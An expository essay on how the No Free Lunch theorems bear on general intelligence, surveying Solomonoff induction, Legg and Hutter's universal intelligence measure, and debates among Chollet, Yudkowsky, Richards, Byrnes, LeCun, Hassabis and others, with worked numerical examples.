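The combination matched the better network on two collections and scored three points below it on the third, CIFAR-100. This is good evidence that nobody has to choose a network by hand for each size of data set. It is weaker evidence about different kinds of problem, because all three collections consist of images. Goldblum and colleagues call several of their experiments proofs of concept, and note that no mathematical proof can establish what real data sets are like.

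### Universal induction

Evidence from past data sets supports a simplicity prior only if future problems resemble past ones. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove a No Free Lunch result for this inference from past to future problems too. If every possible series of problems has equal weight, the problems already solved give no information about the next one.

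In a simplified model of evolution, each creature carries a fixed function from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same numbers, and it survives a day only if its function returns that day's number unchanged. After the numbers 4, 8 and 11, every survivor is right about all three. But if the original population contained all functions equally often, only 1 in 19 survivors will pass a test on a new number. Natural selection can strengthen a useful bias, but it can't produce one from a uniform start.

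Ebtekar and colleagues don't dispute that real data are simple, but they ask what that simplicity is relative to. A program's length depends on the programming language, and a suitable language can give almost any chosen function a short program. They therefore favor predictors that can be described briefly to someone with access to all the information already available. A trained language model meets this standard because a short command can download it, but a list of next year's share prices does not.

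Their method builds on Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It combines the predictions of all possible programs and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Suppose a prediction's loss is 1 bit if it gave the actual outcome a probability of 1/2, 2 bits if it gave it 1/4, and so on. A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, so the combination's total loss never exceeds that program's by more than 10 bits, however long the sequence.

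Ebtekar and colleagues proved that a rival can beat their version by no more than the extra information about the data already contained in the rival's code, plus a constant. Like the justification for cross-validation, this one is relative. It guarantees that no realistic rival will do much better, but the predictions could still be poor.

No computer can carry out the full method, and *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains why no substitute can do everything the method is supposed to do. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gave a probability of at most 1/2. A computer can produce this sequence, but the predictor never learns to predict it. The argument, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1963, shows without any averaging that no learner a computer can run will succeed on every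 pattern a computer can produce.

### Explaining why a learner works

The theorems also provide a test for explanations of why a learner works. Since no learner does well on everything, the explanation has to name the regularity that the learner exploits in its problems. Ebtekar and colleagues criticize as misleading the common explanation that neural networks work because they can approximate any function, since histograms can too. This ability explains how a network can fit its training data, but not why it is right about new cases.

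The success of convolutional networks has a better explanation. They look for the same features in every part of an image, which works well on photographs because a cat looks much the same in the left corner as in the right. This explanation depends on a regularity in the data, so researchers can check how well the networks do without it. Goldblum and colleagues turned tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images, with one pixel for each column. Position means nothing in these images, but the networks still predicted new cases well, so they must also exploit some other regularity. Goldblum and colleagues think it is simplicity, because an error limit calculated from the networks' training errors and compressed size came close to their actual test errors.

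## Whether the theorems rule out general intelligence

People often use the theorems to argue that no general-purpose learning algorithm exists, as Lattimore and Hutter point out in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*. Applied to intelligence, the argument is that general intelligence is impossible because it would have to outperform other algorithms on average over all possible problems, and no algorithm does.

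The logic is sound, and Wolpert and Macready proved the premise about algorithms under the conditions already described. The dispute is over what a general intelligence would have to do. Almost all possible problems have no pattern, and few people would call a machine unintelligent for failing to predict coin tosses. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls it absurd to treat random and structured data as equally likely in the real world, and adds that the theorems would contradict experience if they made general intelligence futile.

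William Dembski, a proponent of intelligent design, used the theorems in a similar way against evolution in his 2002 book *No Free Lunch*. He reasoned that natural selection does no better than blind search on average, so its success requires a designer who supplied information about the problem. Wolpert reviewed the book and rejected the argument as too vague to assess. He also objected that species change one another's environments as they evolve, whereas the theorems apply to searches of a fixed target function.

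### Chollet, Yudkowsky and the price of generality

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software Keras, used the theorem in a 2017 essay to argue against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI slightly better than humans at solving problems designs a better AI, which designs a still better one, and so on. He wrote that "general" intelligence does not exist, because no problem-solving algorithm can outperform random chance across all possible problems. In his view, human intelligence is specialized in being human, just as an octopus's is specialized in being an octopus.

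Eliezer Yudkowsky, who studies the risks of advanced AI, answered him in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky accepted the mathematics but argued that some predictors are more general than others. He compared several ways of predicting the flips of a coin that may be biased. One rule always gives heads a probability of 73%. Another, Laplace's rule of succession, gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails, which is 1/2 before any flips and 5/6 after four heads in a row.

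If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, the fixed rule is better at first, but Laplace's rule nearly catches up within a few hundred flips. If the coin lands heads 7% of the time, Laplace's rule adjusts to that too, but the fixed rule never does. A person can also spot a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails, where Laplace's rule would only settle on a probability of 1/3 for heads. If it could be run, Solomonoff induction would find any pattern that a short enough program can produce. Each of these predictors does well in a wider range of environments than the one before it.

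On flips with no pattern, Laplace's rule does slightly worse than always predicting 50%. Yudkowsky wrote that generality of this kind "may not be a free lunch, but it's not all that expensive". Over 1,000 flips, always predicting 50% has a loss of 1,000 bits. Laplace's rule loses at most 1,004.7 bits on any sequence, and only 474 if 900 of the flips are heads.

Chollet also doubted that a newborn human brain could learn to control an octopus's body. Yudkowsky replied that a brain built for hands might resemble either the fixed rule or Laplace's rule with a head start. A version of Laplace's rule that begins as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails also gives heads a 73% chance, but after 1,000 real flips with only 70 heads, it gives heads a 13% chance. A strong inductive bias therefore need not be permanent, and only experiments could show whether the brain's is.

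Yudkowsky's other example was the Moon, where people can walk although none of their ancestors did, because the regularities they rely on also hold there. He agreed that humans would fail in a universe where the future bore no relation to the past. Both men therefore treat intelligence as relative to a class of problems. They disagree about how broad the human class is, and the theorem can't settle that.

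### Doing a task and building something that does it

Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher at McGill University, gave a more careful version of the argument on a podcast in 2022. He said mathematicians have proved artificial general intelligence (AGI) impossible if it means being good at literally anything. But he added that the proof covers all possible tasks, including bizarre ones nobody needs, and that no such proof exists for the tasks people care about. He still doubted that one system would ever fold proteins, manage traffic, manufacture new materials and chat about someone's grandmother.

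He based this doubt on experiments. In the interview excerpts in *Blake Richards on why he is skeptical of existential risk*, he cites Gato, a DeepMind model trained on many kinds of task, and reads its results as showing that training within one domain still helped more than training across all of them. That is a reasonable kind of evidence, but it concerns the methods of 2022, not averages over all functions.

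Byrnes (2022), in *Response to Blake Richards*, objected that Richards had overlooked the difference between folding proteins and building a system that folds proteins. An AI as general as a competent human wouldn't need to know how proteins fold, because it could download AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, or read the literature and try to invent something like it. Byrnes imagined giving the mathematician John von Neumann 30 years, a computer cluster and all the relevant papers. Von Neumann might be able to build a protein-folding program or, with other papers and equipment, a robot traffic guard or a materials factory. These tasks have little in common, but working out what each one needs and building it draws on many of the same skills.

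The theorem still applies here. Von Neumann's procedure for turning data into a working predictor would itself be a learning algorithm, just as Scientist A's use of cross-validation was. Wolpert likewise argues that if someone recorded how search algorithms perform on real problems and trained a learner on the results, the learning theorem would limit that learner too. But Byrnes's argument only requires real engineering problems to have enough in common for skill at one to help with others. The range of things people have built is good evidence that these problems do.

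Some of the disagreement is about what "general" means. Richards suggested that a society of specialists is good at many things, and wondered whether anyone would call it an AGI. Byrnes said he certainly would, since he takes "general" to mean "not specific", as in "in general, Boston has nice weather", rather than "universal".

Richards also expected that an AI good at writing code might not be good at much else. More recent models are evidence against this. In The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini program, says today's models are strong at both code and mathematics, and that their reasoning keeps getting more general. However, he thinks they still can't learn from experience.

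### LeCun and Hassabis

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, argued against the concept of general intelligence on another podcast in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said the concept makes no sense because people use it to mean human-level intelligence, and human intelligence is highly specialized. He called people's belief that their intelligence is general "simply an illusion". His example was chess, which humans play badly compared with machines because they don't have enough memory to explore many sequences of moves.

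Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that the theorem means any finite system must, in practice, specialize to some degree in the problems it is learning. But he argued that a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. His model was the Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program, and he described human brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines. As for chess, he found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game.

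Hassabis's theoretical claim is true of running programs but not of learning them. A Turing machine can run any program it is given, but a learner has to find the right one from data, and Putnam's argument rules out a computable learner that always succeeds. But Hassabis doesn't need such a strong claim. He also mentioned chess, science and the Boeing 747, which are evidence that human abilities are very broad, and this is what most people mean by "general".

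### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

LeCun and three co-authors published a fuller version of his case in February 2026, in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They propose that the field stop aiming for AGI and aim instead for a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills.

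They reply directly to Hassabis that even if brains are approximate Turing machines, limits on memory, time and attention mean that people can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems". This is certainly true. A function that gives a yes or no for every combination of 60 yes-or-no inputs has 2<sup>60</sup> outputs, and storing one with no pattern takes about 144 petabytes. But the sliver is tiny only when every function counts equally, as in the uniform average. Nearly all the functions outside the sliver have no pattern, so failing at them is weak evidence of how well people handle problems that do have one.

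Goldfeder and colleagues also use the theorem to reject other definitions of AGI. They argue that definitions claiming true generality "fall prey" to it, because no single algorithm works best for every problem. This argument would defeat a definition that required a system to be the best at every possible problem. But of the seven definitions they list, they reject only two as infeasible, and neither has that requirement. One asks for human-level performance or better on "a wide range of tasks". The other is Legg and Hutter's, which covers every computable environment but gives most of them very little weight.

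They reject four more of the seven definitions as inconsistent, because each limits itself to human abilities or to some set of tasks yet calls the result general. This is an objection to the word "general" and gives no reason to think a system meeting one of those definitions couldn't exist.

Goldfeder and colleagues' own proposal also depends on excluding most problems. If every target function has equal weight, no system learns new tasks faster than any other on average, so we can't use speed of adaptation to compare systems. The proposal avoids this by counting only useful tasks, although it leaves open how to define usefulness. Supporters of AGI can restrict their definitions in the same way.

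### Finite energy

Goldfeder and colleagues restate the theorem in terms of energy. A system that uses a finite amount of energy on a few tasks will do better at them than a system that spreads the same amount over infinitely many, because each task's share approaches zero as the number of tasks grows.

The energy argument is different from the theorem, since it could hold even if every task had a simple pattern. The theorem would hold even for a learner with unlimited energy, because the data contain no information about new inputs.

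The energy argument assumes that the system divides its energy evenly, but the system could spend half on the most important task, a quarter on the next, and so on. Every task would then get some energy, and the top ten would get 99.9% of it. The argument also assumes that work on one task doesn't help with another. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when they share a structure, but they warn of "negative transfer", in which tasks compete for a model's capacity and make each other worse. Only experiments can show which effect is stronger for a given set of tasks.

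### Proteins and laundry

Their main example is that the same AI should not fold both proteins and laundry. They expect a system that does both to be worse at folding proteins than a specialist, and they give the theorem and negative transfer as reasons.

The theorem doesn't imply this, as an example from the eight functions on three inputs shows. Suppose a learner sees a function's first two outputs and has to predict the third. In one job the functions are constant, 000 and 111, and in another they alternate, 010 and 101. Copying the previous output is always right in the constant job, and reversing it is always right in the alternating job. Scientist A uses whichever rule would have predicted the second output from the first, and so is always right in both.

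| Learner | Right on the constant job | Right on the alternating job | Right on the other four functions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always copy | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 8 |
| Always reverse | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 8 |
| Scientist A | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 8 |

Scientist A matches each specialist at its own job and loses only on the four functions that belong to neither job. Two jobs conflict only when they look the same but need different answers, as 000 and 001 do after the outputs 0, 0. A single system could easily tell which job it had, because a sequence of amino acids doesn't look like a pile of shirts.

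Goldfeder and colleagues make an exception for systems that specialize internally, for example by sending each task to a dedicated part of the model. This exception makes their claim mostly about engineering. Goldblum and colleagues' combined image network is a small example of such a system. It matched or nearly matched the better of its two parts on each collection of images.

### Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence

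Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure that covers far more than human tasks. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The agent chooses actions, and the environment responds with observations and rewards, which add up to at most 1. The agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V(π, μ)

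where π is the agent, μ is an environment and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there. The sum covers every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.

Legg and Hutter chose unequal weights partly because nobody can spread equal weights over infinitely many environments. Unequal weights also mean that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, since the theorem requires shuffled versions of the same function to be equally likely.

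An example from Legg and Hutter shows the difference this makes. A questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" for each one. The player gets the note after answering yes and loses it after answering no. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player will say yes every time. But suppose the questioner secretly plans to shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth note, so that only a player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might survive. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence means choosing what is most likely to work given what the agent knows, even if it sometimes fails. The plan to shoot takes extra words to describe, so their measure would normally give that version of the game less weight than the ordinary one. If all possible games were weighted equally, the player could learn nothing about the thirteenth note from the first twelve.

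Goldfeder and colleagues call this definition infeasible because no system with finite resources could perform well in so many environments. But the weights have a finite total, and a finite number of environments account for almost all of that total. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that agents that can run on a computer can come as close as we like to the score of any agent. Such an agent might still need far more computing power than anyone will ever have.

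The more serious problem is that an environment's complexity depends on the reference machine, the computer whose programs describe it. Legg and Hutter admitted that a different machine can change which of two agents scores higher. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the machines are simple, but had found no fully satisfactory way to choose a machine. The 2015 paper shows that for any agent a computer can run, some reference machine gives that agent a score close to the maximum.

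### Generality relative to a set of tasks

Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that nobody can define general intelligence without saying which tasks count and how much. Majumdar defines AGI relative to a family of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a measure of performance and a resource budget, and proves that changing the distribution can change whether a system qualifies. The proof takes a system that does well at one task and badly at another, which qualifies when all the probability is on the first task but not when it is all on the second.

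This is correct, but it would apply to almost any broad ability. An all-round athlete who can't swim would fail a test made up only of swimming, yet could still win a decathlon. Majumdar concludes that claims about AGI are undefined, rather than false, when they don't name a distribution.

Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can disqualify a system. The proof doesn't support this, because it uses a change larger than the failure rate that the definition allows. Suppose a system must succeed on at least 95% of tasks to qualify, and it succeeds on 99%. Moving 1% of the distribution's weight to a task it always fails lowers its success rate only to about 98%. Disqualifying the system would require moving just over 4%.

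The same point about distributions applies to tests of real models. In March 2025, researchers at the University of California, San Diego found that judges in a Turing test took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans, as Erika Johnson reports for the university. Four scholars there have since argued that current language models count as AGI by reasonable standards. In the extracts in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they treat humans as clearly having general intelligence and a pocket calculator as clearly lacking it, and see no need for an exact boundary.

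The Turing test result is evidence that one system can deal with many of the subjects people bring up in conversation. It doesn't show how the system would do on other kinds of task, and it can't confirm or refute the theorem, which is about an average over all possible functions. The theorem applies to GPT-4.5 as it does to any other learner, so GPT-4.5 does no better than guessing when averaged over all those functions. It could still hold a convincing conversation because conversations have many patterns that most possible functions lack.
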